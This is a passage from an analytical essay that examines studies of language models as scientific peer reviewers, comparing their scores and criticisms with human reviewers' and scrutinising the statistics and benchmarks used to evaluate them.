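*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested twenty current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against this kind of baseline. The models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027 in November 2026, after the human reviews came out and before the decisions, so none could have learned the outcome in training. Across all 36,464 submissions with three public reviews, one reviewer's rating correlated with the average of the other two at 0.20. By the formulas above, this implies that two reviewers' ratings correlate at about 0.15, and that a perfect model would correlate at about 0.51 with the average of two reviewers.

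Guo asked each model for each paper's percentile among all submissions. Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated with the average of two reviewers at 0.44, while a third reviewer's correlation with that average was 0.23 on the same 99 papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32 on 119 papers, against 0.14 for the third reviewer. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for Opus's lead over the third reviewer runs from −0.01 to 0.42, but sixteen of the twenty models also did better than the single reviewer on a separate set of 24 papers. The best current models probably predict a panel's ranking better than one more reviewer would, and Opus may not be far from the highest correlation possible given how much reviewers disagree.

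### The human baseline in Review Arcade

Hatzel and colleagues tested six weaker models, the strongest of them GPT-5.4, and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their 984 papers come from ACL Rolling Review in 2024 and 2025, and a third are rejections, which most collections of such papers lack. Reviewers there score papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The best combination of model and prompt had a mean absolute error of 0.65 against the average human score, compared with 0.68 for giving every paper a 2.5. Human reviewers had an error of 0.25, so Hatzel and colleagues conclude that models are not competitive with people on this measure.

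That human figure is probably too low. If a paper has two reviews and the average includes both, each reviewer is only half as far from the average as from the other reviewer. If a paper has one review, the error is zero because that review is the average. The results for rejected papers suggest that single-review papers may have been counted. The human error there is 0.04, which is hard to believe on a scale with half-point steps. According to the paper, it comes from the 26 rejected papers that had more than one review. But the result would also be 0.04 if those 26 had an average error of half a point and the roughly 300 others counted as zero.

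On accepted papers, which had two reviews on average, the human error is 0.30. If the average score includes the reviewer's own, two reviewers of the same paper were about 0.6 points apart. With their best prompts, the models were between 0.55 and 0.73 points from the average. In that case, most of the apparent gap between models and reviewers disappears, but this doesn't make the models better than people, because an average is an easier target than a single reviewer's score.

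The correlations err in the other direction, in the models' favour. Hatzel and colleagues compare the model with whichever human review is closest to its score, and set the result beside the ordinary correlation between human reviewers. The best model reached 0.385, against 0.264 for people. This comparison is unfair, because choosing the closest review after seeing the model's score can produce a correlation even when the model's scores are random. Suppose every paper has two reviews, which correlate at 0.21, and a model draws its scores at random from a bell curve with the same average and spread as the reviewers' scores. Its scores will correlate at about 0.4 with the closer review. The real inflation must have been smaller, because many papers had only one review and because a model that gives higher scores than both reviewers gains little from the choice (Llama-3.3-70B averaged only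 0.09 on accepted papers).

The choice of prompt also adds uncertainty. The researchers tried five, from a bare request for a review to the full guidelines with the persona of a strict senior reviewer. GPT-5.4-mini's error on accepted papers was 0.58 with its best prompt and 0.88 on average across the five, and no prompt was best for every model. The researchers picked the best prompt using the same papers they report results on, so the averages better indicate what an ordinary user would get. For every model, that average error was larger than the error from always answering 2.5.

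GPT-5.4 agreed moderately with reviewers' written comments, identifying 48% of the weaknesses they named in accepted papers and 54% in rejected ones. These figures come from a judge model that the researchers did not check against human readers.

### Predicting the decision

Models can also be compared with conference decisions, which might seem more reliable than individual reviewers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez collected 300 ICLR 2026 papers for *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, split equally among orals, posters and rejections. They matched each oral with a poster and a rejected paper on a similar topic, and removed any mention of the decision from the files. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then each reviewed every paper once, without web search.

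All three models gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude had a median rating of 4 for rejected papers and 6 for both posters and orals. Gemini's medians were two points higher in all three categories, and it rated 16 rejected papers an 8. None of the models separated posters from orals, whereas the human median rose from 4 for rejected papers to 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for orals.

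The size of the gap between models and people is harder to establish. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic should convert to AUC because both rest on the same count of pairs. With 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers there are 20,000 pairs, but the published statistics don't fit that number. If it were right, human ratings would have separated the groups worse than every model did, even though the human result is by far the most significant. The statistics do fit 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, which would make the AUC 0.69 for Gemini, 0.75 for Claude, 0.79 for GPT-5.4 and 0.92 for the human ratings.

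Human ratings have three advantages in this comparison. They average several reviews, while each model wrote only one. Half of the accepted papers in the sample are orals, compared with 4% of those ICLR accepted, and orals are largely the papers that reviewers rated highest. Most importantly, the ratings influenced the decisions. However, the discussion cannot have moved the ratings towards the outcome, because the public record holds no final version of that year's reviews, as *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) points out.

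The rating scale may also partly explain the failure to separate posters from orals. ICLR's ratings that year went up in steps of two, and a model that gives most good papers a 6 cannot rank them. Guo compared ratings with percentiles on 40 papers from ICLR 2026. Ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, while their percentiles reached 0.66 and 0.72. Gemini 4 Argon's AUC rose from 0.84 with ratings to 0.92 with percentiles. The percentiles evidently reflected differences between papers that the ratings did not. Whether they would also separate posters from orals is an open question.

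Another problem is that newer models may remember the papers. Given only the titles of decided ICLR 2026 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author in 27 cases and was right every time. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it claimed to recognise, though it would normally have accepted about five. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez reduced this risk by choosing models whose training data ended before the papers were submitted. Guo excluded papers that a model recognised, and has registered further tests against the ICLR 2027 decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

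Baumann and colleagues used AI reviews from the conference itself. They studied 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and at least one that Emi's software had labelled as AI-generated. The average human score predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI score. Baumann and colleagues see this gap as a practical drawback of relying on reviewers whose judgements are alike. But ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and only a fifth of all reviews carried the AI label, so the human average usually combined more scores. An average of three human scores would also predict decisions better than a single human score. The area chairs read the AI-generated reviews too, since these were official reviews, so both AUCs measure influence on the decision as well as agreement with it.

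### Agreement among models

The same study offers better evidence that AI reviewers reach similar judgements. Baumann and colleagues generated new reviews of 60 ICLR papers with agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude. They found a weak correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores, but the correlation between human reviewers was no stronger, at 0.14. The AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other much more strongly, at 0.49.

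Under the noise model, a perfect AI reviewer would correlate with one human reviewer at $\sqrt{0.14} \approx 0.37$, so one that correlates at 0.15 has a correlation of about $0.15 / 0.37 \approx 0.40$ with the shared human view. Two such AI reviewers, with nothing else in common, would correlate with each other at $0.40^2 = 0.16$. The actual figure is three times as high. On these rough numbers (60 papers is not many), about two-thirds of the agreement among AI reviewers comes from something they share with each other but not with human reviewers. It could be a common bias or something real that people overlook, and correlations alone don't show which.

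AI reviews are also more alike in meaning and style than human reviews. Baumann and colleagues represented each review's meaning and style as a vector and measured how closely the vectors' directions matched, with 1 for identical directions. Two human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.81, and two AI reviews averaged 0.88. For reviews of different papers, the human figure was 0.47, against 0.55 for Claude and 0.65 for GPT-5.1. Stock phrasing accounts for some of the similarity. Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers included the phrase "how does the method handle", whereas no common phrase in the human reviews appeared for as many as 1% of papers. But the gap widened when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so boilerplate in the summaries does not explain it.

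Among reviews actually submitted to ICLR 2026, the difference was much smaller, with 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The reviewers who used AI presumably used many models and prompts, and some of the remaining reviews were written with some AI assistance.

Shared errors limit what a conference can gain by adding models. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had eight models from different developers review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, and Kimi K3 agreed most closely. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

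A simple calculation gives a sense of how strong the overlap has to be. If a model is as noisy as a human reviewer, people's errors are independent, and any two models' errors correlate at $c$, then eight models are worth

$$n = \frac{8}{1 + 7c}$$

human reviewers. A value of $c$ between 0.24 and 0.33 gives the 2.4 to 3.0 that Wei and colleagues observed. At those values even an unlimited number of models would be worth only three or four reviewers. Wei and colleagues' own estimate allows for some correlation among human errors, so this is only an approximation.

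The eight models together also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

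Nine models also acted as area chairs. According to Newsroom America, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the original human reviews. The conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews, so the gap is weaker evidence against the AI reviews than it seems.

### Generous and harsh models

Researchers often describe AI reviewers as too generous. In the simulated reviews by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine open-weight models, all now old, and found that their scores were 3 to 5 points above the human scores and had a correlation of about 0.15 with them. Giving the models the full text instead of the abstract brought no proportionate improvement.

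Akella and colleagues also report errors of 4.5 to 6.2 points on the papers that people rated lowest, and about 1 point or less on those they rated highest. They infer that the models judge strong papers fairly well. But a model that gave every paper an 8 would show the same pattern, and these models' average scores were between 7.6 and 9.0. Their finding that the models' scores track citations better than human scores do is more interesting, but papers with five years of citations were public long before the models were trained, so the models may have already known which ones became famous.

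Some models rate papers higher than human reviewers do, and others rate them lower. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Llama-3.3-70B rated the ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher than the reviewers did, and GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points lower. Most models were also more confident than the reviewers, even when their ratings were conservative. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), three of the six automated reviewers each rated at least 96% of 150 papers as a weak accept or better, while ICLR was accepting about a quarter of its submissions.

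The newest models tend to be harsh, and the change between versions can be abrupt. Guo gave successive versions of Claude Opus the same papers and the same prompt. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated 82% of the papers on the accept side of the scale, while Opus 5.5, from September, rated 12% there and human reviewers 31%. On 183 randomly chosen submissions the drop was 52 percentage points, and two generations of Gemini differed by 53 points on a smaller set. Telling both versions of Opus that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers widened the gap, raising Opus 4.6 to 92% and leaving Opus 5.5 at 12%.

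To see where the change came from, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the reviews and had each version rate both its own criticisms and the other's. Replacing Opus 4.6's criticisms with Opus 5.5's lowered the share of accepted papers by 35 percentage points, averaged across the two raters, and by the same amount when GPT-6.1 Sol did the rating. The share still fell by 24 points when the criticisms were rewritten neutrally, keeping every technical point but dropping the evaluative words. Most of this part of the drift therefore comes from what the newer model criticises rather than from its tone. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6.

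The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 between their percentiles. A conference that accepted papers above a fixed AI score would have to reset the threshold with every new version, while one that used only the ranking would be less affected by version changes. The ratings also make few distinctions between papers. Guo's twenty models gave one of the two middle ratings in 473 of 475 reviews, compared with 60 of 72 human reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol gave reject-side ratings even to 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at major conferences and that it did not recognise.

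### Asking the same model twice

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may give the same paper a different score on a second review, even when nothing has changed.

Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes an October 2026 study by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland. They collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten runs for each paper under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a little over 30%.

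Voss considers this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, but requiring ten identical scores is a severe test. A 5.5% chance of departing from the paper's usual score in each run would be enough to produce the 56.5%. The scores also stayed within one point across all ten runs for at least 91.5% of papers. Two human reviewers of the same paper differ by much more than that. The comparison is not exact, because it compares one model's consistency with itself to the agreement between two different people. None of these studies asked a reviewer to judge the same paper twice without remembering the first review.

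Other results on consistency between runs vary widely. Hatzel and colleagues ran four models three times on each paper, and at least one score differed for 40.5% of papers. The share ranged from 9% for Llama-3.3-70B with one prompt to 85% for Qwen3.6-35B with another. Llama was among the most consistent models but had the largest average error, so a consistent model is not necessarily accurate. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Claude Sonnet gave a different rating on the second attempt for only 6% of papers when asked only for a rating.

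Correlation between runs matters more for ranking, and it is much higher in recent models. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 between runs of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that rated 11,513 papers from their abstracts. In Guo's tests, two runs of the same version of Opus correlated at 0.87 and 0.94. This low noise helps explain how such a model can beat a human reviewer at predicting a panel. Averaging several runs would remove most of the remaining noise, but not any bias that recurs in every run.

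### How people and models weigh the criteria

Models and reviewers also differ in what they criticise. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses in their 300 papers into 14 themes. Models complained more often about missing comparisons with existing methods, and people about how much computation a method needs. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that nearly all of their 12 models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than reviewers did. The difference was 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20 for GPT-5-mini. Several models gave a larger share to reproducibility, meaning whether a paper contains enough detail for others to repeat the work. Because these are shares of a total, extra comments on one subject reduce the share of all the others, so a model that makes many requests for detail could have a lower share for clarity even if it mentions clarity as often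 as a person would. Reviewers may also criticise clarity more because a confusing paper takes them more time and effort to read, which is not a burden for a model.

Even reviewers who agree about a paper's qualities can disagree about the overall score. Suppose two reviewers both give a paper 3 for soundness, 3 for presentation and 2 for contribution, on scales from 1 to 4. One recommends acceptance because the work is sound, while the other recommends rejection because it contributes little. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, use the term "preference function" for the rule that turns scores on such criteria into an overall score.

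The usual way to estimate one is linear regression, which gives each criterion a fixed weight. That rules out a reviewer who cares about novelty only if the proof is right. Kitch and Shah prove that when preferences really do interact like this, a linear model's estimates can be about as bad as random guesses, and it can even get the order of importance wrong. They assume only that the function never falls when a criterion rises:

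$$f(x) \le f(y) \quad \text{whenever } x_c \le y_c \text{ for every criterion } c$$

Their method fits a function of this kind to the reviews, with a penalty for straying from a linear one. It sets the size of the penalty by checking predictions on reviews held back from the fit. The method can therefore fit nonlinear preferences while losing little when preferences are linear.

In the ICLR 2026 reviews, contribution predicted the overall rating far better than soundness or presentation did, though all three mattered. Kitch and Shah then measured how far each reviewer departed from the common rule:

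$$b = \text{overall rating} - f(\text{soundness}, \text{presentation}, \text{contribution})$$

A positive $b$ means that the reviewer gave a higher overall rating than most reviewers would after giving the same marks on the criteria. Under a simplified model of how ratings lead to decisions, removing these departures would change nearly 16% of decisions. So part of what the noise model treats as a reviewer's personal departure may be a consistent difference in values. The estimate needs some caution because reviewers may choose the overall rating first and fill in the criteria to match. A reviewer who rejects a paper for a reason the three criteria don't cover would also count as departing from the rule.

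The same method can compare models with people. Using an existing set of human and AI reviews, Kitch and Shah found that GPT-4o's preference function was closer to the human one than Llama 3.1 70B's was, and that GPT-4o applied its own more consistently. Both models are long out of date. A model can also match the human preference function and still reach different verdicts, because it marks the criteria differently. In Guo's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the lowest mark for soundness in 22% to 24% of their reviews, compared with 7% to 8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Every review with that mark put the paper on the reject side.

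## Is a review that matches expert opinion also correct?

This time, a single AI reviewer makes four criticisms of the invented paper about software that predicts which patients will return to hospital. One is the false complaint that the training and test data share patients, another is the true complaint about an equation, and the other two are new.

| AI reviewer's criticism | Did a human reviewer make it? | Does the paper have the fault? |
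|---|---|---|
| All the patients came from one hospital | Yes | Yes |
| The same patients are in both datasets | Yes | No |
| An equation is wrong | No | Yes |
| The patients' ages are missing | No | No |

Half of these criticisms match a human one, and a different half are correct. If the AI reviewer left out the equation error, its precision as a measure of agreement would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, but the share of its criticisms that are correct would fall to 1/3. Leaving out the false complaint about the datasets, which a human reviewer also made, would have the opposite effect. A developer who tuned the model for agreement would therefore train it to make the false complaint and omit the equation error. Recall has the same problem, because making the false complaint raises it and finding the equation error does not.

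In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and marked the answers against solutions from the experts who had set the problems. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer was right in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

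These mistakes were found because the researchers looked into the disagreements and an expert can redo a calculation. The researchers would have had no reason to check an answer that matched a wrong solution. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes such shared errors a little more likely.

Judging by agreement could also distort a whole literature. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models an AI referee that accepts every paper agreeing with its own answer to a question, and accepts a dissenting paper with probability $r$, whether or not the paper is right. Let $q$ be the chance that an independently researched paper is right. If the AI's own answer is wrong, most of the accepted papers will be wrong whenever

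$$r < \frac{1-q}{q}$$

Suppose researchers submit 100 papers, of which 80 are right and 20 share the AI's mistake. A referee with $r = 0.2$ accepts 16 of the 80 and all of the 20, so 20 of the 36 accepted papers give the wrong answer. In this model, the referee cannot tell good dissent from bad. Agreement scores don't show whether real AI reviewers can, because they don't measure correctness.

### Scientists check the criticisms one by one

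Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of correctness so far, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They recruited 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, and chose 82 papers that matched the scientists' specialities. Seventy-three papers came from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals. Thirty-eight were in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. Each paper had public reviews and a public pre-review version, so the models could read the same manuscript as the human reviewers.

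The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all since superseded. Each worked as an agent that could open the supplementary files, read the authors' code and search the web, although the researchers blocked the publishers' sites. Each could list up to five criticisms and had to support them with quotations.

The scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 review items from the human and AI reviews. They first judged whether each item was correct, meaning that the paper had the fault and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, with 1 for marginal matters such as typos. If it scored at least 1, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A false criticism therefore received no credit for significance or evidence. Items that were correct, highly significant and well supported counted as "fully positive".

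For each paper, the scientists also named the best and the worst of the human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

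GPT-5.2's fully positive rate was 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models were statistically level with that reviewer. All three models made more false or unclear criticisms than the top-rated human, whose share was 7.7%, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's lead comes mostly from how significant its criticisms were. Dividing the fully positive rate by the rates for correctness and evidence suggests that about 72% of its correct criticisms reached the top level of significance, compared with about 57% for the top-rated human.

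### How often agreement and correctness came apart

The same study shows how often a criticism can fall into each row of the table about the hospital paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. There were 65,704 pairs to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 as a judge and corrected the totals for its error rate on 164 pairs that people had labelled.

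By this count, 74% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched one from a human reviewer, and 26% raised an issue that no human had raised. The scientists judged 84.4% of the matched criticisms correct and 81.8% of the unmatched ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Multiplying these figures gives a rough breakdown of everything the AI reviewers wrote:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
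| A human made the same criticism | 62% | 12% |
| No human made it | 21% | 5% |

Scoring the AI reviewers by agreement would have misjudged about a third of their criticisms. It would have given credit for the 12% that matched a human reviewer's but were incorrect, and treated the 21% that were correct but unmatched as false alarms. A match with a human reviewer was hardly any evidence that a criticism was correct.

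That last result may be overstated. The judge compared each AI criticism with about two dozen human ones, and a single false match could put it in the matched group, so the two groups are probably more mixed than they should be. Some of the 12% may also be criticisms that the human reviewer expressed clearly and the model did not. Scientists also rated unmatched criticisms somewhat less important on average, giving the highest significance rating to 57.6% of the correct ones, compared with 63.5% for matched criticisms. Still, nearly half of the issues that no human had raised were rated fully positive.

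AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped much more than human reviewers' did. Of all pairs of criticisms from two different reviews, 21% matched when both reviewers were models and about 3% when both were human. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, averaging 4.2 criticisms against 8.8 for the human ones. Two identical lists of four criticisms make 16 pairs, of which four match, or 25%. Two identical lists of nine make 81 pairs, of which nine match, or 11%. Adjusted for length, an AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another model's list, and a human criticism had about 0.3 in another person's. The models therefore overlapped roughly three times as much as people did, rather than six or seven times.

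A single AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, and another human made 26%. These rates are similar mostly because human reviewers' criticisms overlap so little. All three models together made only 46% of a human reviewer's criticisms, although they commented on the same part of the paper in 83% of cases.

### Five criticisms at most, and only published papers

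The five-item limit may have helped the models, although Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe it as a stricter test for them. A reviewer who can list only five criticisms will leave out typos and small requests, whereas the human reviewers were writing for an editor and had reason to include them. A small request is usually correct but can never count as fully positive. These extra items would raise the human reviewers' score for correctness and lower their score for significance, and the published gaps are in the same directions.

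The models compare less well with human reviewers on counts than on percentages. Across all ratings, the top-rated humans produced 544 fully positive items and GPT-5.2 produced 259. The best human reviewer would have given an author about twice as many useful criticisms as GPT-5.2, but also more that were less useful. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's as equal to or better than the top-rated human's 48.6% of the time, so they preferred the human review slightly more than half the time.

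These data don't show what the models would have added with more room. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, found that the hard part is choosing which concerns to keep. On a small set of ICLR papers, a pool of 256 AI-generated concerns covered 79% of what the reviewers had raised, weighted by seriousness. The best possible choice of 32 concerns would have kept all of that coverage, but methods given only the paper kept 40% to 44%. Some of that loss is unavoidable because reviewers disagree so much about what to raise. Parsa and Rezaei separately assessed whether concerns missing from the old reviews might be valid.

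All 82 papers in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues were later published. The models read the versions from before review, which had real faults, but presumably few that revision couldn't fix. A conference or journal most needs reviewers to catch papers it should reject, and the study includes none of these. The earliest paper came out in January 2020, so the models' training data may have included some of the published articles, or even their published reviews. Blocking the publishers' websites doesn't stop a model from drawing on that data. In nine comments, scientists objected that a model had cited evidence from after the manuscript's date.

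The ratings were not blind either. Scientists had to say which AI reviewers matched the best human, and the models' format of claims and quotations would have identified them anyway. That format probably helped the models' scores for evidence, since the human reviewers were not told to quote anything.

### How well do experts agree about correctness?

A second scientist rated 908 of the items independently. The two agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time, which sounds reassuring until one allows for chance. Cohen's kappa does this with

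$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.28. That implies a $p_e$ of about 0.80, which is what one would expect if each scientist called 89% of items correct. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, because kappa tends to be low when nearly every item gets the same answer. AC1 puts chance agreement at about 0.20 here and comes out at 0.82, which they class as almost perfect.

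Neither statistic is very informative about the items that matter most, the ones a scientist rejected. If each scientist rejected 11% of items and they disagreed on 14.2%, then both rejected about 4%, so when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Random disagreement of this kind would not by itself make models look worse than people, because it affects the ratings of both. But it means that an "incorrect" rating in this study is often one specialist's opinion.

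The comments that scientists added show where their judgements depend on opinion. The researchers sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, one criticism generated by GPT-5.2 was that a particle physics paper had not documented its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the collaboration at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such material internal and nobody expects its authors to publish it.

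An editor might reasonably want to know that, but in this case the model described the paper accurately and the expert defended a custom. If a field's customs are bad, an AI reviewer that points this out will score poorly on agreement with the field's experts.

Other weaknesses were plain errors, such as the 37 comments in which scientists said that a model had reported something missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript describes that correction in an equation and several lines of text. The researchers attribute these errors to the way the models handle long material. An agent that fills its context window summarises what it has read so far and can lose details it needs later. Scientists also complained of excessive or out-of-scope demands (46 comments), repetition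 among the three models (28) and vague or long-winded reviews (24).

Of 132 favourable comments, 45 concerned statistical and methodological rigour, more than any other subject. Another 28 praised the models for reading the authors' code. Reviewing a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the code with the text and found that a reader could not tell which of two formulas the authors had used. No other reviewer on the panel had checked this. The expert was impressed and admitted to not doing such checks regularly because they take too long.

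### PeerReview Bench

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be impractical, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, which covers 78 of the papers and uses a judge model in place of the scientists. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's items that the judge rates fully positive. Recall is based on the human items that two scientists both rated fully positive, and is the share of those that the AI reviewer also raised.

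This notion of precision improves on agreement because it can credit a true fault that nobody else saw and deny credit for a shared mistake. Recall still depends on what the human reviewers noticed. Among models limited to five items, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest combined score ($F_1$), 50.9, with precision of 75.5% and recall of 38.4%. GPT-5.4 was much more precise, at 93.8%, but its recall was 26.6%. When GPT-5.4 could list up to 15 items, its recall rose to 42.3% and its precision did not fall, so the five-item limit had been lowering its recall.

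The precision figures depend on the judge's accuracy. The researchers validated three candidate judges against the scientists' ratings, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than a second scientist did. But scientists called about 89% of these items correct, so a judge that marked every item correct would have agreed about as often. Overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that the judge can recognise a false criticism.

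The benchmark's results for the three original AI reviewers suggest that its judge is lenient:

| AI reviewer | Fully positive, according to scientists | Fully positive, according to the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

Dropping four papers cannot explain a gap of 29 points, and a new set of reviews probably wouldn't either. The judge also scores some models more leniently than others. It puts GPT-5.2 more than 35 points ahead of Gemini, whereas the scientists put it 10 points ahead. PeerReview Bench therefore replaces agreement with human reviewers with a model's ratings, and it is uncertain how closely those ratings match expert opinion. A developer who trained against the benchmark would be optimising for what the judge rates highly.

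### PRISM's answer key

Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to list the actual flaws in each of 1,000 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They collected the flaws that human and AI reviewers had named. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then read each paper, discarded the criticisms it classed as invalid and sorted the rest into critical and minor flaws. Loc and colleagues call the merged list a consensus, though a flaw is included if just one reviewer raised it and the judge model accepted it. A reviewer's recall is the share of the listed flaws that the reviewer named.

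Reviewer2, a system from 2024, named 59% of the critical flaws, compared with 34% for human reviewers. The other four AI systems named between 22% and 33%.

PRISM gives credit for a valid flaw that only one reviewer saw, so it avoids the main fault of agreement scores. But it builds its list of flaws from the reviewers' own points, so the list omits any flaw that they all missed. The length of each review also matters. If the judge accepts 12 points from one reviewer and six from another, with two in common, the list has 16 flaws and the recalls are 0.75 and 0.38. If the judge is lenient, the reviewer who writes more will have the higher recall.

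The judge may well have been lenient. It found no invented critical flaws in the corpus, from either human or AI reviewers. Loc and colleagues conclude that criticisms rated critical stay factually grounded. But the procedure, as they describe it, discards invalid flaws before sorting the rest by severity, so an invented critical flaw may have been unable to appear in the count.

Loc and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's separate novelty score is narrower than its name suggests. It measures how well earlier papers support the claims a reviewer chose to make, so a reviewer can score well by choosing claims that are easy to support. The researchers tried a second judge model on part of the data but left checking against human judgement for future work.

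### Planting contradictions

AI reviewers can also be tested on errors deliberately inserted into papers. Clanuwat's team first had a model rewrite random passages so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. Some of the contradictions affected the abstract and others only trivial details, so the results were hard to compare. The team then had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw a graph of each paper, linking its main claims to the secondary claims, evidence, methods and theorems that support them. They measured an error's severity by the number of links between the altered statement and the nearest main claim, with 0 for a main claim itself. For each paper, they picked one statement at every distance and made a separate copy of the paper with only that statement changed to create a contradiction. This produced 1,164 test cases from 257 papers at five conferences.

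Another model, o3, judged whether a review had identified the contradiction. It was right 99.9% of the time on unaltered papers but recognised only 86.8% of real detections, so the published detection rates are somewhat too low.

The team's own system, which reads a paper in three passes before it writes a review, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times the rate of the next best system. A contradiction counted as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it. All the systems generally caught a smaller share of contradictions that were further from the main claims, which suggests that the measure of severity works. Much of the improvement came from replacing an older GPT model with Claude Sonnet 4, a better model but now well out of date itself, though the three passes also added a large gain.

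The experiment also gives some direct evidence that a system can agree with human reviewers without being good at finding errors. Of the four systems compared, AgentReview produced the reviews most like human ones, both in their text and in the mix of subjects they criticised, but it was much worse than the three-pass system at finding contradictions. The three-pass system wrote less about clarity and novelty than people do, and more about validity. On ICLR papers, however, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.59, compared with 0.20 for AgentReview, so the system that was better at finding errors was also closer to the reviewers' overall verdicts. The systems used different models, so it is hard to say what caused either pattern.

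A contradiction is a narrow kind of fault, and the reviewer only has to notice that two statements don't fit together. Authors who have misunderstood something usually write a consistent paper, because they believe the mistake throughout.

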